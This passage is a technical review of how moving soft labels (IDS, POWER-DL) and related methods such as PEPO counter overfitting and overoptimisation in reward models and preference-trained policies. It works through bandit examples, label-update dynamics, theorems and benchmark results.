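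IDS never lowers the estimated reward of arm 3, although Zhu and colleagues describe its effect as an implicit penalty on rarely seen arms. The estimate stays at its starting value, above that of the equally bad arm 2, and the estimated gap between arms 1 and 3 is about half the true one. An illustration in the paper shows IDS recovering the true rewards, which it does not do in this case. When a bandit's arms start with equal rewards, leaving the rare arms alone is enough to keep them from ending up far above the best of the frequently compared arms, because the rewards of the frequently compared arms still add up to about zero. A neural network may start with unequal scores, and the same behaviour then preserves its initial ranking.

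### Weighting pairs by confidence

Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the verdicts hard and changing the weight of each pair instead. Each pair has a stored confidence c, which starts at 1 and moves towards p by the same rule. The pair's loss is multiplied by max(2c − 1, 0), so a confidence of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.8, and a confidence of 0.5 or less removes the pair from training.

The argument for the weighted version is theoretical. According to the paper's proof, the original algorithm with unlimited data can come to rest only where all rewards are equal, which would mean it had learned nothing. The weighted version can come to rest at the true rewards.

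However, the proof does not quite match the algorithm. In the proof, if the label for "arm 1 is better" is q for the 731 verdicts favouring arm 1, it is 1 − q for the 269 favouring arm 2, so the two groups of labels move towards opposite predictions. In the algorithm as written, both groups move towards the same prediction, p. Any set of rewards then stops changing once the labels match its predictions, and where training ends depends on how fast the labels move compared with the rewards.

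The weighted version also did worse than the original in preliminary experiments, and it overfitted. Zhu and colleagues suggest that guarantees for unlimited data may not reflect performance when samples are few compared with parameters. There may also be a simpler reason. As in geometric-averaged DPO, the weight makes each update smaller but leaves the target at 1, so a pair with one verdict and a confidence above one half still has no finite margin at which the updates stop.

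### The experiments

The bandit experiment used 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 arms, some of which were rarely compared by design. The learning rate was 0.01 and γ was 0.001. Under ordinary training, the expected loss on new comparisons fell and then rose, and subtracting the pessimistic penalty did not prevent this. Under IDS, the loss kept falling until it converged.

Zhu and colleagues then computed the best policy for each learned reward, starting from a uniform reference and gradually relaxing the KL penalty. With IDS, the policy approached the highest possible true reward, while both alternatives overoptimised. The researchers suggest that pessimism failed because the rewards in this experiment were unbounded.

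They ran only one random seed, to keep the plot readable, and note that the results depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled. One run can show that the failure occurs and that IDS can avoid it, but not how often either happens.

The neural experiments used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, already trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, as the true reward to measure against. This reward model relabelled the comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry model, and smaller ones with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters learned from the new labels. PPO then trained a 125-million-parameter Pythia model against the learned rewards, with a very small KL coefficient of 0.001, which left the policy fairly free to exploit any errors in those rewards.

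Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under IDS continued to fall. Larger reward models gained more after the first epoch, possibly because their predictions made better labels. For the policy stage, Zhu and colleagues used the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the lowest evaluation loss from each method, so ordinary training also benefited from early stopping. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model still began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while the policy trained with the IDS reward model kept improving.

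On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, ordinary training lost little test accuracy and the reward models differed only slightly in loss, but the true rewards of the resulting policies differed considerably. Policy training favours responses that the reward model scores highly, so a few badly overrated responses can affect the policy more than they affect an average over test pairs.

When training with IDS, Zhu and colleagues found it useful to return at the end of each epoch to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, because bad labels in one epoch could damage the model. They kept the test set separate, so this did not contaminate the reported losses. But returning to the best checkpoint prevents a model from ending an epoch with a higher validation loss than it started with, whatever labels it trains on. Some of the steady improvement may therefore come from this step, and the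 paper has no comparison that separates its effect from that of the moving labels.

Using a larger reward model as the truth is common. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also simulates its preference labels with a "gold" reward model much larger than the ones in training. This choice suits the method in the IDS experiments, because the simulated annotator makes only the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model describes. Human annotators can also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. A reward model would learn that bias from many pairs, predict it confidently, and move the labels towards it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute to both problems, but their analysis covers only variance.

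Another difference is that two arms of the bandit can be compared a thousand times, but in most language preference datasets a given pair of responses appears once. If coverage meant only the number of verdicts per pair, every pair would be rare and IDS would pull every label towards one half. IDS can work on language only because similar pairs change the network in similar ways. When many pairs change it in the same way, the prediction for each of them moves quickly and its label stays close to the verdict. The bandit analysis does not model this sharing, so it supports the neural results only by analogy.

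### A teacher that is still learning

IDS is closely related to knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from the soft predictions of a teacher model. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that soft labels can produce a better student even when the two networks have the same size and structure. One earlier method trains a series of students, each starting once its teacher has reached its lowest evaluation loss. IDS instead uses a single network, whose predictions at the end of one epoch become part of its training data for the next.

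DP3O is closer to ordinary distillation because its teacher is fixed. The original verdict keeps a constant weight in DP3O's labels, whereas IDS multiplies that weight by 1 − γ at each update. At γ = 0.7, the verdict's direct weight in the label is 30 per cent after one update and less than 3 per cent after three. After that, the verdict affects the label mainly through what the network has already learned from it.

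The timing of the first label update therefore matters. If the network has already memorised a mistaken verdict, p is close to 1 and the update leaves the label where it was. Updating labels after one epoch, when the network has seen each verdict only once, can correct mistaken labels before the network memorises them.

*Command A* uses soft labels more cautiously. Its developers trained their reward model with soft targets and, as in distillation, took labels from other models, using an ensemble of reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality samples. They trained on those samples for only one epoch because they had seen a collapse on the second, and this early stopping controlled the memorisation.

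### When the model in training is the policy

The same arithmetic applies to DPO, with the margin h replacing the reward gap. *Sail into the Headwind* uses almost the same three-armed bandit to show that training a policy directly does not avoid the problem. A bad arm wins its only comparison with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 0.10. When this happens, DPO, IPO and SimPO all produce policies whose expected true reward is more than 0.15 below the best available. The example restricts the policy's parameters to between 0 and 1, so the failure occurs even when the margin is finite.

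DPO and IPO fail here even though both discourage the policy from moving away from its reference. Zhu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that keeping a policy close to its starting point could serve as a practical form of pessimism, and that their analysis helped to justify it. The bandit in *Sail into the Headwind* shows that staying close to the reference policy offers little protection if that policy already gives a bad arm a third of the probability.

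A policy's starting point may also be more useful than a reward model's. An untrained reward model's scores carry little information, so preserving them on rare pairs only avoids a large error. A policy starts as a working language model, and its initial odds between two responses may be more reliable than one annotator's judgement. *Sail into the Headwind* criticises earlier label updates, including IDS, because they do not guarantee that the policy stays close to a non-uniform initial model where coverage is poor.

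That criticism applies more to the theory behind IDS than to its update rule. The theory starts from equal rewards and has the labels on rare pairs settle at one half. The update rule moves each label towards the current p, so if the label on a pair with one verdict moves fast enough, training stops changing p while it is still near its starting value, whatever that is. In DPO, holding a pair there keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses, even though p is one half. In SimPO without a target margin, pulling rare pairs to p = 1/2 would instead make the two responses' average log-probabilities equal, which could change the initial model considerably.

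Restoring the best checkpoint is also harder to justify for a policy than for a reward model. A reward model is used to predict preferences, so its loss on held-out comparisons is a sensible basis for choosing a checkpoint. But a policy is used to write responses, and conservative DPO's poor plans showed that predicting preferences well does not guarantee good ones. Choosing a checkpoint by response quality would require generating and judging new responses after each epoch.

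Memorisation may be a bigger obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, policies memorised flipped labels far more readily than an explicit reward model did, so a policy's p may already match a wrong label by the first label update.

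## Moving labels towards the point where the gradient vanishes

IDS moves a label towards the reward model's prediction because that prediction may be more reliable than one annotator's verdict. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Paria Rashidinejad and Yuandong Tian of Meta derive a similar update from the label that would leave the policy unchanged, which they call the stationary label. Training begins with the annotators' verdicts and moves each label towards its stationary value, so that pairs with little support in the data gradually stop changing the policy. Their method, POWER-DL, combines these dynamic labels (DL) with a new preference loss, POWER. It computes the stationary labels from the policy, so it needs no separate reward model.

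### Two ways for chance to mislead a policy

Reward hacking means optimising an imperfect measure of quality until behaviour gets worse. Rashidinejad and Tian study cases in which chance alone makes the measure imperfect. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks better than it is, as when a bad bandit arm wins its only comparison. In Type II reward hacking, a decent response looks worse than it is. Type II does the most damage when the initial model already gives the decent response often, because training then removes something the model did well. Rashidinejad and Tian use small bandits to prove that many preference optimisation methods are vulnerable to both types.

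A three-armed bandit shows how Type II works. Suppose the initial model picks arm A 80 per cent of the time and arms B and C 10 per cent each. Arm A has a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the model's expected reward is 0.8. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of B and C, which split evenly, and one comparison of A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A loses that comparison with probability 0.27.

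If A loses, DPO with a hard label eventually drives its probability to zero. A larger β only delays this, because no finite margin minimises the loss.

IPO stops at a finite margin, so β matters more here. The probability of A falls from 80 per cent to about 3 per cent at β = 0.1, to 60 per cent at β = 0.5, and to 76 per cent at β = 2. A strong penalty therefore limits this fall, but it also limits how far the policy can move on pairs with good evidence.

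Relying on the reference policy is a problem because its probabilities show which responses it tends to write, and these can differ greatly from the responses compared in the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested this in a bandit with three arms, whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The best arm supplies 93 per cent of the responses in the data. They compared DPO with χ²PO, a version of DPO with a stricter penalty for leaving the reference policy. χ²PO did better than DPO when the reference matched the data. When the reference put 99.95 per cent of its probability on a bad arm, χ²PO failed because it treated the best arm's low reference probability as a sign that the arm's reward was uncertain. DPO also failed, because the data rarely compared the bad arms and it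 could easily overrate one of them.

This kind of mismatch is common. Barla and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer training a smaller model on that dataset cannot look up how probable each response was under the model that wrote it. Moving the labels doesn't require these probabilities, because the updates depend on how far training has shifted the policy on each pair.

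### The label that leaves the policy alone

Suppose several annotators judge the same pair, and a share m of them prefer y₁. Give each verdict the same label l, meaning the probability that the recorded winner really is better. A verdict for y₁ then gives y₁ a label of l, and a verdict for y₂ gives it a label of 1 − l. The average label for y₁ is

ml + (1 − m)(1 − l)

With the label held constant while taking the gradient, the average push on the margin is p minus this quantity. Setting the push to zero and solving for l gives the stationary label:

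l* = (p + m − 1) / (2m − 1)

The formula has no answer at m = 1/2, where the verdicts cancel and the average label is one half whatever l is. The update rule then moves the label part of the way towards l*:

l ← (1 − γ)l + γl*, starting from l = 1

The stationary label behaves differently for a pair with one verdict and a pair with many.

| Share of verdicts for y₁, m | Implied preference, p | Stationary label, l* |
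|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single verdict) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (a single verdict) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.731 (many verdicts) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.731 (many verdicts) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 0.731 (many verdicts) | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| 0.731 (many verdicts) | 0.90 | 1.37 |

For the pair with many verdicts, the stationary label reaches 1 when the policy matches the annotators' actual split. The original hard labels are then already stationary, so a policy that has learned the correct preference can keep it. This avoids the difficulty in the theory behind IDS, where labels with unlimited data could stop changing only if all the rewards were equal. If the policy becomes more confident than the annotators, l* exceeds 1 and is no longer a probability, much like the labels in robust DPO.

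For the pair with a single verdict, m = 1 and the formula reduces to l* = p, so the stationary label equals the implied preference. The formula then does not move the policy towards a particular answer, because any value of p is stationary once the label has reached it.

Where a pair ends up therefore depends on how fast its margin moves relative to its label. In a bandit, the gradient from a pair is proportional to how often the data compare it, while γ is the same for every pair. As in the IDS bandit, the margin moves faster than the label on frequent pairs and slower on rare ones. Rashidinejad and Tian prove a version of this result, with conditions on how fast the labels move. In the example above, arm A's single loss would start with a label of 1 for B, but that label would soon fall to the policy's p, leaving A close to its initial 80 per cent.

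This protection comes from ignoring lone verdicts, which also discards useful evidence because a single verdict is usually right. In the same bandit, arm A wins a single comparison with B 73 per cent of the time. Suppose a policy starts with p = 0.6 for y₁, 0.6 is a trustworthy estimate of the chance that y₁ is better, and an annotator who is right 73 per cent of the time picks y₂. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that y₁ is better at about 0.36. A hard label pushes p below this, towards 0, while a label that moves very quickly leaves p above it, near 0.6.

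### From many verdicts to one

Language preference datasets rarely contain repeated verdicts on the same two responses. In their language model experiments, Rashidinejad and Tian set the empirical preference for each pair to its recorded label, which amounts to putting m = 1 everywhere. The update becomes

q ← (1 − γ)q + γp

where q is the label of the recorded winner. This is the same formula as in IDS, with the policy's implied preference in place of the reward model's prediction.

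The simplification removes the number of comparisons from the formula, so, as with IDS, coverage can affect the outcome only through the parameters that similar pairs share. If a pair resembles few others, or conflicts with them, p stays low and its label falls.

This test cannot distinguish a correct judgement about something unusual from a mistake. For example, the initial model might strongly prefer a common misconception, with p = 0.1 for the right answer, while an annotator picks the right answer. Under a hard label, the initial push towards the right answer has a magnitude of 0.9, among the strongest in the dataset. A moving label falls towards 0.1 and weakens that push, unless other pairs teach the model the same correction first.

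### How the labels enter POWER

POWER starts from an objective that rewards a policy for its weighted entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, in which some responses count more than others. Rashidinejad and Tian weight each response by the inverse of its length. For a policy that maximises expected reward plus β times this entropy, setting the derivative to zero gives the reward of a response:

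r(x, y) = β[log π(y | x) + 1] / |y| + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison, as it does in DPO. This leaves the margin

h = β[log π_θ(y₁ | x) + 1] / |y₁| − β[log π_θ(y₂ | x) + 1] / |y₂|

Apart from the two 1s, this is SimPO's margin without the target. The 1s come from differentiating π log π, and they have little effect for long responses. If y₁ has 100 tokens and y₂ has 200, the 1s add 0.005β to the margin.

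With y₁ as the recorded winner, the loss for a pair is

−q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h) − ηβ log π_θ(y₁ | x) / |y₁|

The label q appears only in the first two terms, which are the usual cross-entropy. The last term, weighted by η, is a supervised term that makes the chosen response more probable. It comes from the part of POWER designed to counter Type I reward hacking. This part chooses a policy that performs well even under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. POWER's theoretical guarantee is that, with enough data, the policy can compete with the best policy that the data cover.

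The supervised term means that the full gradient does not vanish when the label reaches p. Differentiating the loss gives

∇_θ loss = (p − q − η) · (β/|y₁|) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y₁ | x) − (p − q) · (β/|y₂|) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y₂ | x)

At q = p, only the preference part of the POWER-DL gradient vanishes. The term with η remains and continues to raise the probability of y₁, even if the annotator chose the wrong response. As p rises above q, the cross-entropy reduces the margin, but this correction weakens as the label moves up towards p. The upward drift is slow when η is small.

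Because POWER has no reference policy in its margin, p reflects the policy's existing preferences from the first step, as in SimPO. Suppose p for y₁ is 0.60 before preference training and the annotator picks y₂. The label for y₁ then starts at 0 and moves towards 0.60. If it reaches 0.60 before the policy changes much, the policy roughly keeps its original preference between the two responses.

The equations are a better guide for implementing the method than the pseudocode in the December 2024 version of *Sail into the Headwind*, which differs from them in two places. One is that the pseudocode starts the labels at 0, whereas the update equation starts them at 1. Under the loss above, starting the recorded winner's label at 0 would reverse every recorded preference.

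The pseudocode also leaves β out of the label update. If the loss uses p = σ(h) but the label moves towards σ(h/β), the two differ unless h = 0 or β = 1. For a positive margin, if β is above 1, the label settles below p and the loss pulls the margin back towards zero. If β is below 1, the label settles above p and the margin keeps growing. In both cases, the label no longer keeps a rare pair near its starting point.

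The number of times training visits a pair matters too. Suppose a program updates a label only when it reaches that pair, and trains for a single pass. If it calculates the loss first, the moving label has no effect at all, because the program never uses the new value. If it updates the label first, then q = 1 − γ(1 − p), and

p − q = −(1 − γ)(1 − p)

The resulting gradient is the hard-label gradient multiplied by 1 − γ. This factor is the same for every pair, so the labels don't distinguish trustworthy pairs from doubtful ones. To do that, a label has to retain information from earlier updates, which requires repeated passes over the data or a program that refreshes stored labels between visits to each pair.

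### What moving the labels adds on benchmarks

Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama-3-8B models in four settings, combining two starting points (a fine-tuned base model and Meta's Instruct model) with two training pipelines. One pipeline uses HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, and the other follows the recipe for Zephyr, an earlier open model trained on UltraFeedback. Comparing POWER with POWER-DL shows the effect of the moving labels. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjust for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

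| Setting | POWER (%) | POWER-DL (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 29.57 | 31.52 | 1.95 |
| HelpSteer2, Instruct | 43.52 | 47.16 | 3.64 |
| Zephyr, base | 23.72 | 27.00 | 3.28 |
| Zephyr, Instruct | 46.93 | 48.97 | 2.04 |

The average gain is 2.7 points, and sampling error on this benchmark is not much smaller. Barla and colleagues report standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points for their AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which they measured against the initial models and without the length adjustment. But the labels helped in all four settings, which would happen only one time in sixteen if each result were an independent coin toss. POWER-DL also has an extra hyperparameter, γ, and tuning it gives more chances to get a good score.

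The paper's main result is a much larger gain, with POWER-DL scoring up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Even the labels' largest gain of 3.64 points would explain little more than a quarter of the AlpacaEval difference. Most of the rest must come from POWER itself, which drops the reference policy, divides log-probabilities by length and adds a supervised term. The first two changes can produce sizeable gains without moving labels. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which makes both, beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

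These results also do not show how much moving labels would help DPO. In DPO, p starts at one half for every pair, so the same verdict would get a different label.

Alignment methods can make a model better at conversation but worse at other tasks, so Rashidinejad and Tian also tested downstream tasks, including the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They report that POWER-DL improves or maintains performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Labels that remove the gradient from doubtful pairs would be expected to preserve existing skills, although the supervised term could have the same effect. They also tested Mistral models and iterative training, in which the policy generates new responses between rounds.

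### Another remedy for poor coverage

Barla and colleagues later addressed overoptimisation with PEPO, a method that leaves the labels unchanged during training. PEPO divides the preference data into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the same language model on each. When generating text, it favours responses that are probable under all the resulting policies. If a response wins a comparison by chance, that comparison appears in only one part of the data, so the policies trained on the other parts can keep the response's probability low.

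Within each part, PEPO also adds a shift to the DPO margin, which lowers the margin needed to fit a verdict. In the theoretical analysis, this shift corresponds to replacing k wins in n comparisons with k wins in n + 2. For a response that won nine times out of ten, this lowers the estimated win rate from 0.90 to 0.75 and the margin from 2.2 to 1.1. For one that won 731 times out of 1,000, the estimate hardly changes. PEPO's theory therefore uses the number of comparisons directly, whereas POWER-DL discards it by treating every language pair as judged once. In their language model experiments, Barla and colleagues treated the shift as a hyperparameter and found its value made little difference.

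Their experiments give some support for acting during training instead of relying on early stopping. When they trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the best win rate, and higher losses often went with better responses. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, provided it used enough separate policies.

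Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with DPO plus a supervised term, which closely resembles the part of POWER meant to prevent Type I reward hacking. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons with the initial Llama model, and DPO with the supervised term won 69.7 per cent. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2 and 72.4 per cent. They did not test POWER or moving labels, so the comparison does not rank PEPO against POWER-DL, but it suggests that methods with a supervised term could still benefit from other protection against poor coverage.

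PEPO has to combine several policies each time it generates text. Barla and colleagues note that it suits the last stage of training better than an intermediate one, because it does not produce a single model to train further. POWER-DL produces an ordinary checkpoint, but its protection depends on labels moving fast enough to stop the policy learning from a chance verdict, and slowly enough to let it learn from a sound one.

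## How fast labels may move relative to the policy

In both IDS and POWER-DL, the right label update rate γ depends on how quickly training changes the margin on each pair.

### Two speeds

Take one pair on its own, and let m be the share of its verdicts that favour y₁. Let q be the average label for y₁ across those verdicts, so q starts at m. In small steps, training then follows two equations:

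dh/dt = s(q − p)

dq/dt = γ(p − q)

Here t is the number of training steps. The push is q − p, the negative of the gradient p − q, so a positive push raises the margin. The learning speed s is the rate at which a push of 1 would change the margin. In a bandit whose arms have separate scores, s is the learning rate times the pair's share of all comparisons, doubled because one score rises as the other falls. Both papers leave out the factor of two, which only rescales the learning rate.

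The label moves at the same rate γ on every pair, while s is larger for pairs that appear often in the data. Zhu and colleagues therefore set γ far above s for rare pairs and far below it for frequent ones. On a frequent pair, the label barely changes while the margin settles, so p approaches the annotators' split m. On a rare pair, the label reaches p before the margin has moved far, so p stays near its starting value.

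### How far one verdict can push

The two equations have the same difference on the right with opposite signs. Dividing the first by s, the second by γ, and adding them gives zero, so one quantity never changes during training:

h + κq = constant, where κ = s/γ

The proof in *Sail into the Headwind* uses an equivalent relation, in which the margin can move only as the label falls. A single verdict's label starts at 1, so its total push on the margin over training is at most 1/γ, whereas a hard label's push has no such limit.

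Training stops when q = p, which gives the final margin:

h = h₀ + κ(m − σ(h))

where h₀ is the starting margin. For a single verdict in favour of y₁ and a starting margin of zero, this becomes h = κσ(−h). The table solves the equation for that pair and for a pair on which 73.1 per cent of many annotators prefer y₁.

| κ | One verdict: final margin | One verdict: final p | Many verdicts: final margin | Many verdicts: final p |
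|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

A single verdict has little effect when κ is 0.1, but at κ = 100 it produces almost as much confidence as a hard label would in an ordinary training run. Moving the label keeps the margin finite but doesn't guarantee that it is small.

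A surprising verdict moves the policy further, because the push starts at 1 − p. Suppose a policy without a reference gives arm A eight times the probability of arm B, with β = 1, and the only annotator picks B. The final odds in favour of A are 7.3 to 1 at κ = 0.1 and 3.7 to 1 at κ = 1, while at κ = 10 the final policy prefers B. Protecting a good starting policy therefore requires κ well below 1 on the pairs that might mislead it.

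Coverage must also differ greatly between rare and frequent pairs for γ to separate them well. With a thousandfold difference, γ can be set so that κ is 0.03 on a rare pair and 30 on a frequent one. After training, p is still 0.50 on the rare pair, which has a single verdict, but reaches 0.70 on the frequent pair, close to the annotators' 0.73. With only a tenfold difference, no choice of γ separates the pairs well. For example, κ might be 0.3 and 3, in which case p ends at 0.53 and 0.60.

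### The two theorems

Theorem 3.3 of Zhu and colleagues covers a frequently compared pair in a reward model whose rewards start out equal. It assumes that training lasts for a time T with

γT ≤ ε ≪ 1 ≪ sT

so the labels hardly move while the margin has plenty of time to settle. Then

|p − m| ≤ max{2(1 − e^(−ε)), exp(−m(1 − m)sT)}

The first term accounts for the small movement of the labels, and the second for unfinished learning. By the theorem, a label starting at 1 is also still at least e^(−ε) at time T. The published proof gives a weaker result because it bounds the square of the gap. Bounding the gap directly gives the theorem as stated, because the average label stays within 1 − e^(−ε) of m and p approaches that average exponentially.

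To illustrate the theorem, the paper sets the learning rate to 1/√n and γ to 1/(nT²), where n is the number of comparisons of the pair. With n = 1,000 and T = 10, the prediction ends within 0.0002 of the annotators' split. But γ is only 0.00001, and a pair with one comparison has a learning speed of about 0.03, so its κ is about 3,200. Given enough time, one verdict would push that pair's margin to about 6.2. The margin is only about 0.15 at T = 10 because training stops then, rather than because the label has moved. These settings therefore satisfy the theorem but would not protect a pair with one comparison in a longer run.

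Theorem 2 of *Sail into the Headwind* covers both frequent and rare pairs and allows any starting margin. It analyses a simplified version of POWER-DL, with β = 1, equal weights for all responses and no supervised term. It takes m to be above one half, and it requires a low speed, a high speed and a small tolerance ε that satisfy

s_low/ε ≤ γ ≤ ½e^(−1/4) · s_high ≤ 1

The factor ½e^(−1/4) is about 0.39. The proof also requires sT to be at least 1 on frequent pairs. The theorem then makes two claims:

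- If s ≤ s_low, the margin at time T is within ε of its starting value.
- If s > s_high, then (p − m)² < exp(−csT), where c is the smaller of p₀(1 − p₀) and m(1 − m), and p₀ is the starting preference.

The claim about rare pairs holds however long training lasts. The conserved quantity implies that, at any time, the margin has moved by κ times the distance between m and the average label q. That distance is at most 1, and the rate condition ensures that κ is at most ε, so the margin never moves by more than ε.

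The claim about frequent pairs has two problems, both of which arise when a pair has a single verdict. In that case m = 1 and therefore c = 0, so the theorem shows only that the squared error is below 1, which is always true. The second term in Theorem 3.3 also becomes 1. Neither theorem therefore shows that a policy will learn from a pair judged once, however fast it learns.

The other problem is that the bound fails in long runs, because it shrinks towards zero as T grows while p stops short of m by (h − h₀)/κ. In the table's example with κ = 10, p never gets above 0.66, so the squared gap never falls below 0.0046. The bound drops below that value once sT exceeds about 27, and the claim is false from then on. The error is in the last step of the published proof, which uses exp(−csT) ≥ exp(−c), an inequality that is false whenever sT > 1 and c > 0. Theorem 3.3 avoids this by limiting γT.

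The result is still useful as an approximation. At κ = 100 the shortfall is about 0.01, far less than the uncertainty in most human preference data.

### The same dynamics in both methods

The equation that Zhu and colleagues analyse gives verdicts for y₁ the label y and verdicts for y₂ the label 1 − y, with y moving towards p:

dh/dt = s[(2m − 1)y + 1 − m − p]

dy/dt = γ(p − y)

If both rates of change are zero, then y = p and (1 − m)(2p − 1) = 0. The only resting point is therefore at p = 1/2, unless m = 1, in which case any p gives a resting point when y = p. The theorem gives a unique resting point for every pair, with no exception for m = 1.

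In the paper's equation, the policy first learns the annotators' preference for a frequent pair and then slowly forgets it. When the policy learns much faster than the labels move, the distance between p and one half shrinks at rate 2(1 − m)γ. With m = 0.731, that distance halves in about 1.3/γ steps. Theorem 3.3 therefore requires training to end before the labels have moved much.

The IDS algorithm itself doesn't behave this way, because it moves every verdict's label towards the same p. The average label starts at m, which gives the equations for h and q at the start of this section. Converting POWER-DL's labels into an average label for y₁ gives the same two equations. The two methods therefore make the same update for a bandit pair treated in isolation, and both keep most of what they have learned about a frequent pair.

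*Sail into the Headwind* criticises IDS for not guaranteeing that the trained model stays close to a non-uniform initial model. This criticism therefore applies to the equation in the IDS paper, not to the algorithm. On rare pairs, the algorithm satisfies the same bound as POWER-DL, from any starting margin. The remaining differences are that POWER-DL trains a policy instead of a reward model and adds a supervised term.

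### When every pair occurs once

Language pairs usually have one verdict each, so any difference in coverage must come from shared parameters. If the pairs did not affect each other and were all learned at the same speed, κ would be the same for all of them.

The equations extend to shared parameters if the recorded winner of every pair is called y₁. Let S_ij be the speed at which a push of 1 on pair j changes the margin of pair i. Then

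dh_i/dt = Σ_j S_ij(q_j − p_j)

S_ij is positive when training on pair j also favours the recorded winner of pair i, and negative when the two verdicts conflict. If the speeds S_ij stay constant during training, so does h_i + Σ_j S_ij q_j/γ. This is the earlier result with contributions from similar pairs added. A group of k pairs that the network treats as identical then behaves like one pair with k verdicts.

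Suppose κ is 0.1 for a pair when no other pair in the data resembles it. Its verdict then moves p only from 0.50 to 0.51. If the data instead contain a hundred such pairs that resemble one another, and their verdicts agree, κ is effectively 10 and p rises to 0.84. If ten of the hundred verdicts disagree with the rest, p settles at 0.78 for the majority's choice, and the labels on those ten verdicts fall from 1 to 0.22. This corrects the ten labels if the verdicts were mistakes, but it overrules the annotators if they noticed something that the network's representation misses.

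The two-speed argument can carry over to language models, but only under conditions that neither theorem covers. The speeds S_ij depend on the network's gradients, which change during training and need not match human ideas of similarity. For example, two responses might have similar gradients because both use bullet points. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the extension from bandits to general models for future work.

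The argument also requires an unusual pair to have a low learning speed of its own. Zhang and colleagues' policies fitted randomly flipped labels perfectly, so a language model can learn a pair's label even when no other pair supports it. If it does so within an epoch or two, κ is large even for isolated pairs, and a slowly moving label offers little protection. Comparing how much a gradient step on a pair changes that pair's margin with how much steps on other pairs change it would show how much a given model differs from the bandit.

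The equations assume plain gradient descent, in which a smaller gradient produces a smaller step. Rashidinejad and Tian trained their language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of recent gradient size. If the labels on all pairs approach p together and the gradients shrink, Adam partly compensates by taking larger steps relative to the gradient. The relative weights of the pairs in a batch still affect the update, but the margin and the label no longer trade off at a fixed rate.

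### Update rates in practice

The effect of γ depends on how often the labels move. If γ = 1 and the labels move after every gradient step, each label equals p after the first step, so the push is zero on every pair and learning stops. If the labels instead move only at the end of each epoch, the policy would learn from hard labels for one full epoch and then stop, which is the same as early stopping.

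Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.7 and the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ in their neural network experiments. By their description, they update the labels once per epoch, so the model takes hundreds of gradient steps with hard labels before the first update. At the start of the second epoch, the push on each pair is 30 per cent of what a hard label would give. If the predictions then stayed fixed, the push would be 9 per cent at the start of the third epoch, and all the epochs after the first would together add only 0.43 of a hard-label epoch at those predictions. IDS at γ = 0.7 therefore looks like a gradual version of early stopping, which helps to explain why such a high γ can work.

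The IDS bandit experiment, with 60 comparisons, a learning rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.001, shows how much the timing of label updates matters. The table treats pairs in isolation and gives the final preferences if the labels move after every gradient step, as in the pseudocode, or once per epoch, as in the paper's description.

| When labels move | Pair compared once: κ | Pair compared once: final p | Pair compared 30 times: κ | Pair compared 30 times: final p |
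|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each step on the full dataset | 0.33 | 0.54 | 10 | 0.66 |
| After each epoch of single-comparison steps | 20 | 0.89 | 600 | 0.73 |

The calculation assumes that y₁ wins the single comparison and 73.1 per cent of the thirty comparisons. With the same γ under both readings, IDS behaves very differently. Under the first, it gives little weight to the rare verdict but also underestimates the preference on the frequent pair. Under the second, it learns the frequent pair almost perfectly but gives the rare verdict far too much weight. Zhu and colleagues report no results for other label rates in either experiment, so there is no evidence of how sensitive IDS is to the label rate.

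Rashidinejad and Tian tried γ = 0.1 and 0.3 for POWER-DL and chose between them by how well the model ranked validation pairs. Plain POWER is the same method with γ = 0, and POWER-DL's moving labels also improved on it in all four settings on Arena-Hard.

| Setting | Chosen γ | Epochs | Lowest possible label in the last epoch | Arena-Hard, POWER (%) | Arena-Hard, POWER-DL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
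| HelpSteer2, base | 0.1 | 5 | 0.66 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, Instruct | 0.1 | 4 | 0.73 | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| Zephyr, base | 0.1 | 2 | 0.90 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| Zephyr, Instruct | 0.3 | 2 | 0.70 | 38.0 | 41.5 |

The fourth column gives the value each label would have if p were always zero, which is (1 − γ) raised to the number of earlier epochs. This assumes that each label moves once per epoch, after training has used it.

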